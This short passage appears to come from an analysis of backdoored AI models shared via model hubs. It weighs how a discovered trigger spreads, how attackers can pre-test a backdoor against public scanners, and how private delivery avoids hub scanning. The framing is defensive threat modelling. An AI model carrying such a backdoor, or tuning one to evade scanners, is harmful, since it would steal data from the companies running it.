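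If the first discovery leads everyone to stop using the model, a bigger audience mostly brings earlier discovery rather than extra income, as a common trigger does. The attacker does better if the payload runs on many systems before the warning spreads, or if some users never hear it. But once investigators know the trigger or the address that received the stolen data, other companies can search their own systems for it. The attacker can train a replacement cheaply but has to attract users again.

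Anyone can run a published scanner, so an attacker can test a backdoored model against it before release. A model that passes will also pass at every company that uses the same scanner. Detection rates measured on backdoors that were not designed to evade the scanner are therefore likely to be too high for a careful attacker. Permissions are much harder to prepare for, because they differ between companies and the attacker usually cannot see them.

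An attacker with a single target avoids most of this risk. If the attacker delivers the model privately, no model hub scans it, so the target has to rely on its own checks and on restricting the model's permissions.
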